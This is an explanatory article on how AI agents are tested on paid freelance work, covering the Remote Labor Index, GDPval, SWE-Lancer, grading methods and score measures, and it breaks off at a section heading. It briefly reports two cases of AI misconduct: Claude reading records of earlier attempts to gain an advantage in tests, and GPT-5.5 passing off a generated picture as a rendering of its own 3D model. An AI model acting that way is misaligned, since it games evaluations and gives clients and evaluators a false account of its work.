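# How the performance of AI agents on paid work is measured, and what the results show

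## What a test of paid work consists of

A test of paid work measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does work that people are normally paid for, such as building a web page, analysing data or designing a product. The tester gives the system a professional's instructions and files, collects what it produces, and grades the result. Researchers and companies have published a series of these tests since 2025, most of them as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. People now cite the scores in claims about which human work AI can do. How well a score supports such a claim depends on choices the testers made, most of which can't be seen from the score alone.

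### Agents, briefs and freelance platforms

The systems under test are AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or desktop software. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar description: an agent perceives its surroundings, acts on them partly on its own initiative, and uses tools when a goal requires them. A chatbot answering one question only returns text. Someone who asks it for a chart of national happiness scores may get a page of code that they then have to run and correct. An agent can open the spreadsheet, write and run the code, read the error message, fix the fault and save a finished file. It can also misread a column at the start and build everything else on that error, which is one reason agents are harder to test than chatbots.

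A model needs other software around it to do any of this. That software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and limits the time and money it can spend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the scaffold and the model together. The same model can therefore score differently in different scaffolds.

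Some of the work in these tests comes from freelance platforms, websites where clients hire independent workers. On Upwork, a client posts a job with its goals, deadline and budget, and freelancers reply with proposals. The client picks one and they agree a contract. If the price is fixed, the client pays into escrow, and Upwork holds the money until the client approves the finished files. Upwork's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports $4.0 billion in transactions through its platforms for 2025 and more than 130 categories of work. Two freelancing terms recur in the tests. The brief is the client's written description of the work, and the deliverable is the set of files that the worker hands over as the finished product.

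Testers turned to paid work because exam scores had stopped showing them how useful a system would be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. It also describes an "evaluation gap" in which test performance often seems to overstate practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, call this a "utility problem" and blame it largely on the choice of tests. They may overstate the role of the tests, since firms can also be slow to adopt a tool that works. Still, a correct exam answer shows only that a model knows something, not that it can give a client a file that opens, follows the brief and has the right numbers in it. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing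 Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, add that a piece of knowledge work is complete only when the next person can inspect it and use it.

### Choosing the job, setting up the agent, running it

Every test of this kind has five stages: choosing the task, setting up the agent, running it, grading the deliverable, and turning the grades into a headline number. One small data-visualisation job can illustrate all five.

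The job comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark in which people judge the work done on whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes the brief, which is for an interactive web page where visitors can explore why some countries score higher than others in the World Happiness Report. A world map must shade each country by its score and show the country's name and exact score when a visitor points at it or clicks on it. A more detailed chart beside or beneath the map must highlight the same country. The scores may come only from a spreadsheet supplied with the brief, and the finished page must be delivered as a self-contained package of web files. The design should also be intuitive and fit the theme of happiness.

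Before running anything, the testers decide whether a job like this belongs in the test. The dashboard qualifies because one person can build it without talking to the client, and a judge can assess it immediately in a browser. Mazeika and colleagues left out categories of work that fail those conditions, such as tutoring (which needs the client), project management (which needs a team) and search-engine optimisation (which takes time to show whether it worked). They also left out content writing, reasoning that AI systems could already do many such projects and that including them would yield little information. Excluding such projects is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it makes the score lower than a representative sample of the freelance market would give.

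Other testers have experts write the tasks from scratch. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this for GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals compare AI output with a human's work without knowing which is which. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) think real commissions are more realistic. They also looked at APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks whose makers used language models during review to make the tasks harder. Outsiders can't tell how far that moved the tasks away from ordinary office work. The choice of tasks, and of who writes them, can affect an agent's score.

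Setting up the agent means choosing a model and a scaffold, then deciding what tools, instructions and time the agent gets. An agent can write the dashboard's code with only a command line, but if it cannot view the page, it cannot see that the colour legend covers South America. In their original runs, Mazeika and colleagues put some models in a command-line scaffold and others on a virtual desktop with mouse, keyboard and screenshots, where a session lasted an hour by default. They also instructed one model to check its output by taking screenshots. Testers use the term "elicitation" for such efforts to get the best performance from a model. Brand and Burnham suspect that several benchmarks involved too little elicitation. For example, Photoshop does not run on the Linux desktop in Mazeika and colleagues' set-up, so an agent with an image-editing job has to use a weaker program.

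The files supplied with a task also affect what the agent has to do. The dashboard task comes with only one spreadsheet, whereas an APEX-Agents task comes with a folder full of duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients, so the agent must first work out what is relevant. Hua and colleagues would count these as different kinds of work, because in the dashboard task somebody has already selected the evidence.

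The agent then receives the brief, works until it stops or time runs out, and leaves its files in a folder. Nobody answers questions during the run. The standard prompt in the Remote Labor Index included the line "Do not ask any questions", and Brand and Burnham found the same one-shot arrangement in all three benchmarks they reviewed. A freelancer, by contrast, would message the client if unsure what a happiness-themed map should look like.

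Test designers also choose how many attempts to give an agent, because its output varies from run to run. Suppose an agent succeeds at the dashboard in 75% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The first measure is called pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k suits a client who can look at three dashboards and keep the best, while pass^k suits a company that puts an agent in front of customers every day. Each attempt also has to start from a clean machine. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts.

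### Grading the deliverable

In the fourth stage, a person or program judges the files the agent produced. Testers have four methods: software tests, rubrics, comparison with a professional's work, and observation of what happens in real use. These methods can lead to different judgements of the same dashboard.

A software test is a small program that inspects the result. It could load the page, move the pointer over Finland and compare the number that appears with the number in the spreadsheet. Software tests are fast, inexpensive and repeatable, but they miss anything their writer did not think to check. Hua and colleagues describe a task in APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, that requires a script to upload a list of user records to a storage service. Six tests confirm that the script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none of them compares the records with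 the original list, so a script that uploads made-up users passes. They checked all 25 public tasks of that type and found 13 in which a deliverable could alter the source data and still pass every test. Tests can also fail acceptable work. Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one folder and failed agents that had saved it elsewhere.

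A rubric is a checklist of requirements. For the dashboard it might include "every country with data has a colour" and "the second chart highlights the selected country". Either a person or an automated judge, which is an AI model that grades in a person's place, checks the work against the list. Rubrics can be used to grade reports and designs that no simple program could assess, but they can miss faults that the list doesn't cover. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which graded answers to business-school case questions, notes that rubric grading generally does not penalise false or unsupported statements outside the stated criteria. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for their freelance projects and dropped them, because a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. The happiness theme, for example, is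 hard to break into checklist items even though it is easy to write down as a requirement.

Comparing the agent's work with a professional's requires no list. The judge weighs the agent's dashboard as a whole against the reference deliverable, which is the one the human freelancer made. The grade still depends on the exact question the judge answers. In the Remote Labor Index, judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, at a standard no lower than the freelancer's. In GDPval, they say which of two outputs they prefer, or call it a tie. A judge can prefer the better-looking of two dashboards without having checked whether its numbers are right, and Brand and Burnham complain that little is known about what testers do to prevent this. The grade also depends on the particular freelancer whose work is used for comparison. Judges for the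 Remote Labor Index forgive minor flaws that the freelancer's version shares, so a careless freelancer makes the test easier to pass.

Observed outcomes are recorded outside the laboratory. They include whether the client paid, whether visitors used the dashboard, and whether somebody had to rebuild it a month later. Companies gather this evidence by monitoring live systems, collecting complaints, and running A/B tests, which split real users between two versions of a product. Of the four kinds of evidence, it is the closest to what a client cares about and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic warns that live signals are noisy and that user feedback is sparse and self-selected. Clients also choose which jobs to give an agent, probably the ones they expect it to manage. If a colleague quietly repaired the map before it went online, the agent gets credit for the repair.

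### From grades to a headline number

Testers then combine the dashboard's grade with the grades of the other jobs, which they can do in more than one way. If a test has two jobs, a $100 logo and a $900 animation, an agent that completes only the logo has done 50% of the jobs and earned 10% of the money. Mazeika and colleagues publish both kinds of figure. Their main one, the automation rate, is the share of projects where human judges find the agent's deliverable at least as good as the professional's, so a cheap project counts as much as an expensive one.

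Scores also depend on whether a test gives partial credit. A dashboard that meets nine of ten rubric items scores 90% with partial credit and zero if all ten are required. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* applied both kinds of rule and found that work could earn high partial credit and still fail on completeness. In head-to-head comparisons, the score depends on how ties are counted. GDPval's win-or-tie rate counts a tie as a success for the AI, while a plain win rate does not.

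Some testers instead publish an Elo rating, a method from chess that converts many pairwise comparisons into scores on one scale. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a statistical study of benchmarks, describes GDPval's version as having no fixed maximum, with a higher rating meaning that judges prefer the output more often. Such a rating can rank agents even if a client would reject the work of all of them. It helps to rate human work on the same scale, as Mazeika and colleagues do. They set the human professionals' rating at 1,000 points, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side.

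### Tasks, projects, jobs and occupations

The dashboard is a project, meaning one complete commission from brief to final files. A task can be much smaller. In testing, it is any piece of work with defined inputs and a way to tell success from failure, such as colouring in the map. Sun and colleagues exclude tasks that small from their benchmark. They reject applying a colour filter to a video but accept moving a running cheetah into footage of another race, because that requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching in one connected piece of work.

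On Upwork, "job" means a posting, often for a single project, but nearly everywhere else it means a position that someone holds. For an analyst at a charity, building the happiness dashboard might be one part of a job that also includes persuading colleagues to send usable data, deciding that another chart is not worth making, and answering calls when the map breaks. An occupation includes everyone who holds that type of position.

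People easily mistake a score on a few tasks for a measure of a whole occupation. If an agent builds some dashboards, a journalist may report that AI can do data analysis, and a reader may conclude that data analysts are replaceable. Hua and colleagues note that a benchmark may be named after a whole profession but sample only a small fraction of its work. GDPval represents each of its 44 occupations with 30 tasks. The same task can also be part of different kinds of work. Compiling a table from a set of reports may be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and a mistake would matter differently in each.

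This gap comes from how testers choose tasks, so adding more tasks would not close it. Testers admit work that one worker can finish alone, from complete instructions, with a result that a judge can assess at once. The analyst's arguments with her colleagues meet none of these conditions. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent with a perfect score on their benchmark might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents reached very high scores, professionals would spend less time producing files and more time delegating and checking, but the profession would remain.

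*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, treats a model as useful once a firm can trust it with the entire workflow, which is a much higher standard than completing parts of it. An agent that has a 95% chance of getting each of ten independent steps right will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. But low project scores can also mislead. An agent that fails the dashboard project because of one misplaced legend has still written most of the code, and an analyst who spots the fault may fix it in a few minutes.

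## Whole freelance projects judged by people

The happiness dashboard is one of 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a US think tank concerned with the dangers of AI, and the US data company Scale AI released this benchmark in October 2025. Clients had paid freelancers for most of these projects before the benchmark existed. In the first results the best agent matched or beat the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 the best figure was 41.3%.

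### Buying finished work

Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those unsuited to a standardised test. They excluded work that needs client contact or a team, open-ended contractor roles, testing of a client's live website, and physical work such as local photography. They also excluded most legal work because its files are full of personal information. Deliverables had to open in a web-based viewer so that judges could inspect them, which ruled out desktop applications and back-end development (the server-side code behind a website). The paper's main text gives 43 eligible categories, but an appendix gives 45.

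They then posted a job on Upwork for each eligible category and asked the people they hired for samples of past work. 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects, at prices from $15 to $200 and an average of $41. The freelancers averaged 2,341 hours and 89 earlier jobs on the platform. After review and cleaning, the final collection had 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues count 207 from the job posts, 7 that they commissioned or bought in categories Upwork doesn't list, and 33 that they found online and used with the makers' permission. Those numbers add up to 247, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

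Cleaning meant replacing company names and logos with invented ones, blurring clients' faces, and arranging each brief under the same three headings: the work, the material provided and the deliverables. The reviewers also checked that the package contained everything needed to finish the job. Brand and Burnham still wonder what might be missing, since they don't know whether the pay was enough to motivate people to make the tasks realistic. For example, a freelancer who gets $41 for an old job may not look for the email in which the client asked for different colours.

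The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories. Accounting and bookkeeping, for example, is not on the list of excluded categories but has no project in the final set. The biggest groups include video, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, games, audio and architecture, and music composition makes up about 6%. Brand and Burnham attribute the tilt toward multimedia to the rule that a judge must be able to see or hear the result. The set also includes web development, data analysis and data extraction, but a score on the Remote Labor Index depends mostly on other kinds of projects.

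The projects are long by the standards of AI testing. Freelancers reported a mean time of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and a mean price of $632.60 (median $200). A few very large projects, of up to 450 hours and $22,500, pull the means up. The highest price is nearly 16% of the $143,991 total for all priced projects.

Among the ten projects open to the public, Brand and Burnham found a set of animations for wireless earbuds that took 60 hours, an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" that took 30, and an apartment redesign that took 22. The hours on the apartment went into three bathroom designs with at least three views of each, six furniture layouts, and separate plans of the lighting, electrical points, floor finishes and toilet installation for the layout the designer picked. The client also wanted the designer to trace a scanned floor plan into a clean CAD file and give the furniture sizes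 in feet and inches, although the scan is metric.

The hours and prices come from the freelancers themselves. Some prices are the professional's estimate of a fair price for doing the job again, and where someone gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues took the midpoint. They have a price for 95% of projects and a time for 84%. Price and time correlate at 0.785 on logarithmic scales, which Brand and Burnham take as a sign that the hours are fairly realistic. This is weak evidence, because freelancers who worked out their hours from the fee they remembered would produce the same correlation. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the times with 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found a similar average. So the projects probably take about as long as ordinary Upwork jobs, though the mix of work differs.

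### How a project gets its grade

The agent receives the brief, the files that come with it, and a list of the formats that the judges' viewer can open. The judges look at the agent's finished files in this viewer, which supports dozens of formats, from spreadsheets to 3D models.

The judges are trained workers and subject experts. They study videos and written guides first, which include faults common in AI work, such as garbled text in a picture or an ordinary image where the client asked for vector graphics. For each project a judge reads the brief, looks through the input files and the freelancer's deliverable, and then examines the agent's. The judge knows which is which. The judge then gives one of three grades, with a written reason:

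1. The agent's version does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the conditions for grade 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's.

Three judges grade independently, and the majority decides. A project counts toward the automation rate if it gets a 2 or a 3, but not a 1. Judges have about 20 minutes. In the first round, they took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. They finished early partly because they can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, and such flaws were easy to find in 2025.

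The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep personal taste out of the grade. A judge who dislikes pastel colours should still pass a pastel dashboard if an ordinary client would accept it. The standard is also strict, so a nearly finished floor plan fails even if someone could correct it in an hour. Because grades 2 and 3 count equally toward the automation rate, an agent doesn't raise its rate by doing better than the freelancer.

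### Elo, dollars earned and autoflation

An automation rate near zero doesn't show whether an agent almost finishes its projects or submits empty folders. To measure this difference, Mazeika and colleagues use Elo ratings, on a scale where human work is rated 1,000. Judges compare two agents' deliverables for the same project, using the freelancer's as a guide, and decide which is closer to completing the project and which is better overall. The judgment of overall quality decides the comparison if both agents completed the project; otherwise, the judgment of completion does.

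A statistical model then finds the set of ratings that best explains all the comparisons. For two competitors with ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that judges favour the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

In the October 2025 results, Manus, a commercial agent, had the highest rating at 509, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest at 411. The 98-point gap means judges should prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time. The same formula gives Manus about a 6% chance against a human, who is rated 1,000. Its actual rate was 2.5%, because one scale fitted to many pairings does not reproduce each of them exactly. The ratings are better for ranking weak agents than for estimating how close any of them is to a professional.

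"Dollars earned" adds up the freelancers' prices for the projects an agent completed. Nobody pays the agent, and the measure ignores what the agent cost to run. Manus completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 of the possible $143,991 (1.2%). Those six averaged about $287 each, which is above the median price, so Manus did not complete only tiny jobs. Its share of the dollars is low mainly because a few very expensive projects make up so much of the total. Two agents with the same automation rate can also differ a lot on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Claude's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

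The last measure, "autoflation", estimates how much cheaper the whole bundle of projects becomes if a buyer uses an AI agent wherever one does the job acceptably for less. The formula is

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), minⱼ cost(AIⱼ)) / Σ cost(H).

Here cost(H) is the freelancer's price for a project, and cost(AIⱼ) is the cost of running agent j on it. If agent j fails, its cost counts as infinite, so the buyer pays the freelancer instead. The sums run over all projects.

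Suppose there are two projects, priced at $200 and $600, and an agent completes only the first, at a cost of $20. Its automation rate is 50%. It has earned $200 of the $800, or 25%. The buyer pays $20 for the first project and $600 for the second, or $620 instead of $800, so autoflation is 1 − 620/800, or 22.5%.

Autoflation describes all the tested agents together, because the formula uses the cheapest successful agent for each project. If a second agent fails the $200 project but completes the $600 one for $50, the bundle costs $70 and autoflation jumps to 91.25%, although each agent still completes only half the projects. Autoflation is also calculated as if the buyer knew in advance which agent would succeed. If the first agent had spent another $20 failing at the $600 project, a real buyer would have paid $640 and saved 20%, and would also have needed somebody to notice the failure.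 In the first round, the agents cost an average of $2.34 per deliverable, but a person's time to check each one could easily cost more.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, describes a measure similar to autoflation called "cost savings", which averages the percentage saved on each project. In the two-project example, savings of 90% and 0% average to 45%, twice the autoflation figure. Anyone who quotes a saving from this benchmark should check which measure was used.

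### Results from October 2025 to November 2026

The table lists the leading results in order, with the older figures from Mazeika and colleagues and from Scale Labs. The right-hand column converts each rate into a number of projects. Mazeika and colleagues say they score agents on 230 private projects and keep the ten public ones for illustration, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240.

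| Results published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| October 2025 | Grok 4; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% each | 5 each |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
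| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | 17.1% | 41 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In the first round, one project separated Manus from Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate, so the order of those early agents is weak evidence of which was better. Progress over the following winter was slow. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 completed nine projects and Opus 4.6 completed ten. Newer models did not always do better, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed only three projects (1.25%), fewer than Manus had completed months earlier.

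Scores rose clearly in the summer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, which was Anthropic's largest improvement over its own earlier models on this test up to then. The testers also gave these models better scaffolds, more time and bigger budgets than the 2025 agents had, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is not due to the models alone. But Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 18 projects, while only one or two had separated the early leaders. Both models ran in the same scaffold, though Fable 5 had the larger budget.

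Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1% and later corrected to 15.8%. Jack Clark gave the early figure in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), on 6 July, and other early reports have the same number. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the testers could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. Depending on how Fable 5 did on the other 22, its rate on all 240 could have been anywhere from 14.6%, which would still have been the highest on record, to 23.8%. The corrected figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the model apparently completed three of the 22. For comparisons with later models, 15.8% is the better figure because their scores also fit a total of 240.

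The newest scores, from the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, appear in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, nearly twice the rate of the next model. The other four models in the top five scored between 17.1% and 21.3%, not far above Fable 5's score in July, so most of the autumn's increase came from one model. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, and that difference alone is more than any other model completed in total. A result this far above the others deserves a close look at how the testers ran the model and which projects it completed. The article mentions a limit of 24 hours and a budget for each project, but it doesn't break down the results by type of work.

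According to the same article, the Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the score doubles every three months. That fits the past year, when the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, just over four doublings in a little more than twelve months. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this rate can't last, because a percentage stops at 100. One more doubling would bring the score to about 83%, after which it couldn't double again. Even at 41.3%, the best agent fell short of the freelancer on 141 of the 240 projects.

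### What failed and what succeeded

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 of the judges' evaluations from the first round and sorted the complaints into four groups. Poor quality was the most common complaint, affecting 45.6% of the agents' deliverables. Incomplete work affected 35.7%, corrupt, empty or unusable files affected 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files affected 14.8%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several faults.

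Many of the faults would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of simple shapes, recorded robotic voice-overs, or produced floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. In some sets of architectural renderings, the house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of these failures to agents' inability to check and repair their own work, especially when checking requires looking at it, moving around in it or playing it.

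In that round, agents succeeded mostly at audio and image work. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Judges accepted Manus's pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook. Agents also did well at writing reports, collecting data from the web, and coding interactive charts.

Agents succeeded at some web development projects and failed at others. Sonnet 4.5 completed a simple web visualisation, the same type of job as the happiness dashboard, and Mazeika and colleagues consider such pages well within agents' reach when they need only code. But they also list web development among the kinds of work where agents failed because they could not check an interactive result by eye. Several of the web games ran correctly but failed because their graphics looked amateurish. The outcome therefore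 seems to depend more on how a page looks and behaves than on whether the agent can write the code.

Data analysis is more similar to the work agents succeeded at. It usually involves finding, processing and charting data and writing up the results, and in 2025 agents could do at least some projects of each kind. Mazeika and colleagues published no success rate for data analysis or any other category, and such rates would have meant little because the best agent had only six successes. Agents would probably have had more successes if the benchmark had included content writing.

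By the summer of 2026 the work had visibly improved, but it was not always good enough. The Center for AI Safety compares different models' work on three projects. In the first, the client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as photorealistic pictures. Fable 5's ring is much better than those of earlier models, but a close look shows that the prongs holding the stone are crude. In the second, a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models' animation is smoother and follows the voice-over better. In the third, the apartment redesign, the newer models' floor plans are more accurate, although GPT-5.5 passed off a generated picture as a rendering of its own 3D model. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables would pass as finished work.

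These examples predate Fable 5.2, and there is no similar account of what changed with it. Welingelichte Kringen lists sound, images, reports and data retrieval as the work that now succeeds, but Scale Labs published that list with the 2025 results. Six successes could all fall in those areas, but ninety-nine must include much other work, such as video, CAD or architecture, unless those areas make up a far larger part of the benchmark than its categories suggest.

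### Why longer projects are not harder for agents

A popular way to summarise what agents can do is the time horizon, best known from the research group METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, researchers need tasks of many lengths and a record of how long each takes a person. They run the model on all of them and fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as human time grows. A simple version of the curve is

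chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. With a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A time horizon expresses an agent's score as a length of human work, such as half a day, to make it easier for a manager to picture. The Center for AI Safety tried to apply this measure to the Remote Labor Index in 2026, once models had succeeded on enough projects to analyse. Using the hours that freelancers had reported, it grouped the projects by human time and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones.

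The time horizon has no sensible value unless the success rate falls clearly as projects get longer. If an agent completes about 18% of one-hour projects and 14% of hundred-hour projects, a curve drawn through those two points gives a 50% horizon of less than a millionth of a second, even though the agent sometimes finishes hundred-hour projects. If the success rate rises with length, b is negative and the horizon becomes the length above which the agent succeeds more than half the time, the opposite of its usual meaning.

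The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that the projects are too different from one another. It accepts that time horizons work in coding, where a longer task usually means more steps of the same kind and more chances to make a mistake. Freelance jobs take people time for unrelated reasons. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for someone with the skill, but agents still can't do either. Digital art may take a person hours, while a current model finishes it in minutes. Brand and Burnham's reading of the public projects fits this explanation, since they found that the long multimedia jobs consist largely of fiddly details. A detail that takes a person an hour of careful mouse work may take an agent one line of code, or the agent may be unable to do it because it can't see the result.

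Under this explanation, longer projects could still be harder within one kind of work, such as architecture, but the benchmark is too small to show whether they are. Its 240 projects average about ten in each of 23 categories, and some lack a reported time. Errors in the freelancers' memories would also flatten the line, because a ten-hour job remembered as thirty hours ends up in the wrong group. GPT-5.5 has only 15 successes in total, so two or three of them can change the slope. Memory errors and small numbers could hide a gentle decline, but they are less likely to hide one as steep as in the four-hour example, where success drops from 80% to 20% between one hour and sixteen.

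The Center for AI Safety thinks the pattern may change as models improve, but for now it keeps the automation rate as its main measure. The flat line means that clients can't reliably judge from a job's length whether an agent can do it. A model with a time horizon of several hours on programming tasks may still be unable to transcribe a three-minute song.

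## Single freelance jobs in web development, data analysis and other fields

GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, but it did far better on two other tests made from Upwork jobs. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it completed 19.6% of a set of small, simple jobs. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 48.5% of the coding tasks it was given from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of freelance software tasks. These results are compatible because the testers chose different jobs and graded them differently.

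### Software tasks with a price

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025, before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. It was the first large benchmark to express a model's score as freelance pay. According to The Decoder, the full collection has 1,400 Upwork projects worth $1 million in total. eWeek's *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research* lists prices from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature.

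The tasks that outside researchers use all come from one product. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a separate version of the benchmark, contains 463 tasks from Upwork postings for the open-source code of Expensify, which makes expense-tracking software. Tan and colleagues work with the same number. The model has to write code in 198 of the tasks, worth $189,300 in total, and choose between other people's proposals in the other 265, worth $264,500. A high score shows that a model can work on this application, but is weaker evidence that it could build a new website from scratch.

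In the choosing tasks, the model acts as a technical manager. When someone reports a software fault, several freelancers may each post a proposal that restates the problem, explains the cause and suggests a fix. The model reads all the proposals and picks one. It earns the task's price if it picks the proposal closest to the fix that ended up in the product.

GPT-5 picked the right proposal 44% of the time. A much smaller model that Tan and colleagues had trained on past decisions of this kind did so 53% of the time. A model that picked at random would be right at most 27% of the time, based on the 39 tasks Tan and colleagues list with two proposals, 61 with three, 36 with four, 57 with five and 72 with six or more.

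A wrong pick can still be a reasonable decision. Tan and colleagues read 339 decisions between competing proposals in public software projects and noted the main reason for each. The most common reason, in 43% of cases, was risk and safety, which includes a preference for small changes that are easy to check. In cases like these, a losing proposal might also have fixed the fault.

In the coding tasks, the model gets the description of the fault and changes the code. The grading program then rebuilds and starts the application and runs an end-to-end test, a script that clicks and types in a browser as a user would. If the fault is that a "save" button loses an expense, the script can enter an expense, press the button and check that the expense appears in the list. A test of a single function might pass even if the button still did nothing. Inspect Evals also gives the model a tool that runs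 the same steps as the grading program, so the model can try out its change before handing it in.

"Dollars earned" has the same meaning as in the Remote Labor Index. A model gets a task's full price if it passes the tests and nothing if it fails. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) applies the same rule to 1,115 other priced tasks, on the grounds that clients often don't pay for partial work unless they have agreed on milestones.

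The table shows the tasks solved and dollars earned in some of Tan and colleagues' coding runs. In the last two rows, another model first turned several draft plans into one, which Gemini then followed.

| Model and set-up | Tasks solved (of 198) | Dollars earned (of $189,300) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 (42.9%) | $80,425 (42.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 96 (48.5%) | $70,625 (37.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 (48.5%) | $70,875 (37.4%) |
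| Gemini 3 Flash with a plan from GPT-5 | 110 (55.6%) | $86,625 (45.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a plan from the small trained model | 110 (55.6%) | $69,875 (36.9%) |

The share of tasks solved is a steadier measure of skill than the dollar total, which a few expensive tasks can swing. Haiku solved 11 fewer tasks than GPT-5 but earned $9,800 more. GPT-5 did better on the cheaper tasks, as those it solved were worth $736 on average and those it failed $1,163. Gemini solved 14 more tasks with the small model's plans than it did alone, but earned $1,000 less.

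In the first results, from early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the choosing tasks. The Decoder reports that it would have earned over $400,000 on the full collection. According to eWeek, models often missed the underlying cause of a fault and so produced the wrong fix.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported scores of 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2 on the coding tasks in the public part of SWE-Lancer. OpenAI doesn't say whether these percentages are shares of tasks or of dollars, and 76.0% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 198. Tan and colleagues used a simple command-line scaffold when they measured GPT-5 at 48.5%, which probably explains part of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The code and discussions behind the tasks are also public, so newer models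 may have been trained on the real fixes. Still, these problems can't easily explain a rise from 26% to 81% in a year.

SWE-Lancer covers repairs and new features in an existing application, but not building a complete application from a client's description. For that work, OpenAI offers demonstrations. OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex build two games over millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), using stock follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug". It also had two models build a landing page and preferred the newer model's version, partly because it showed the yearly plan as a discounted monthly price. These examples show what the model can produce, but they give no success rate because they lack a fixed set of briefs and a count of failures.

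### Simple jobs from eight fields

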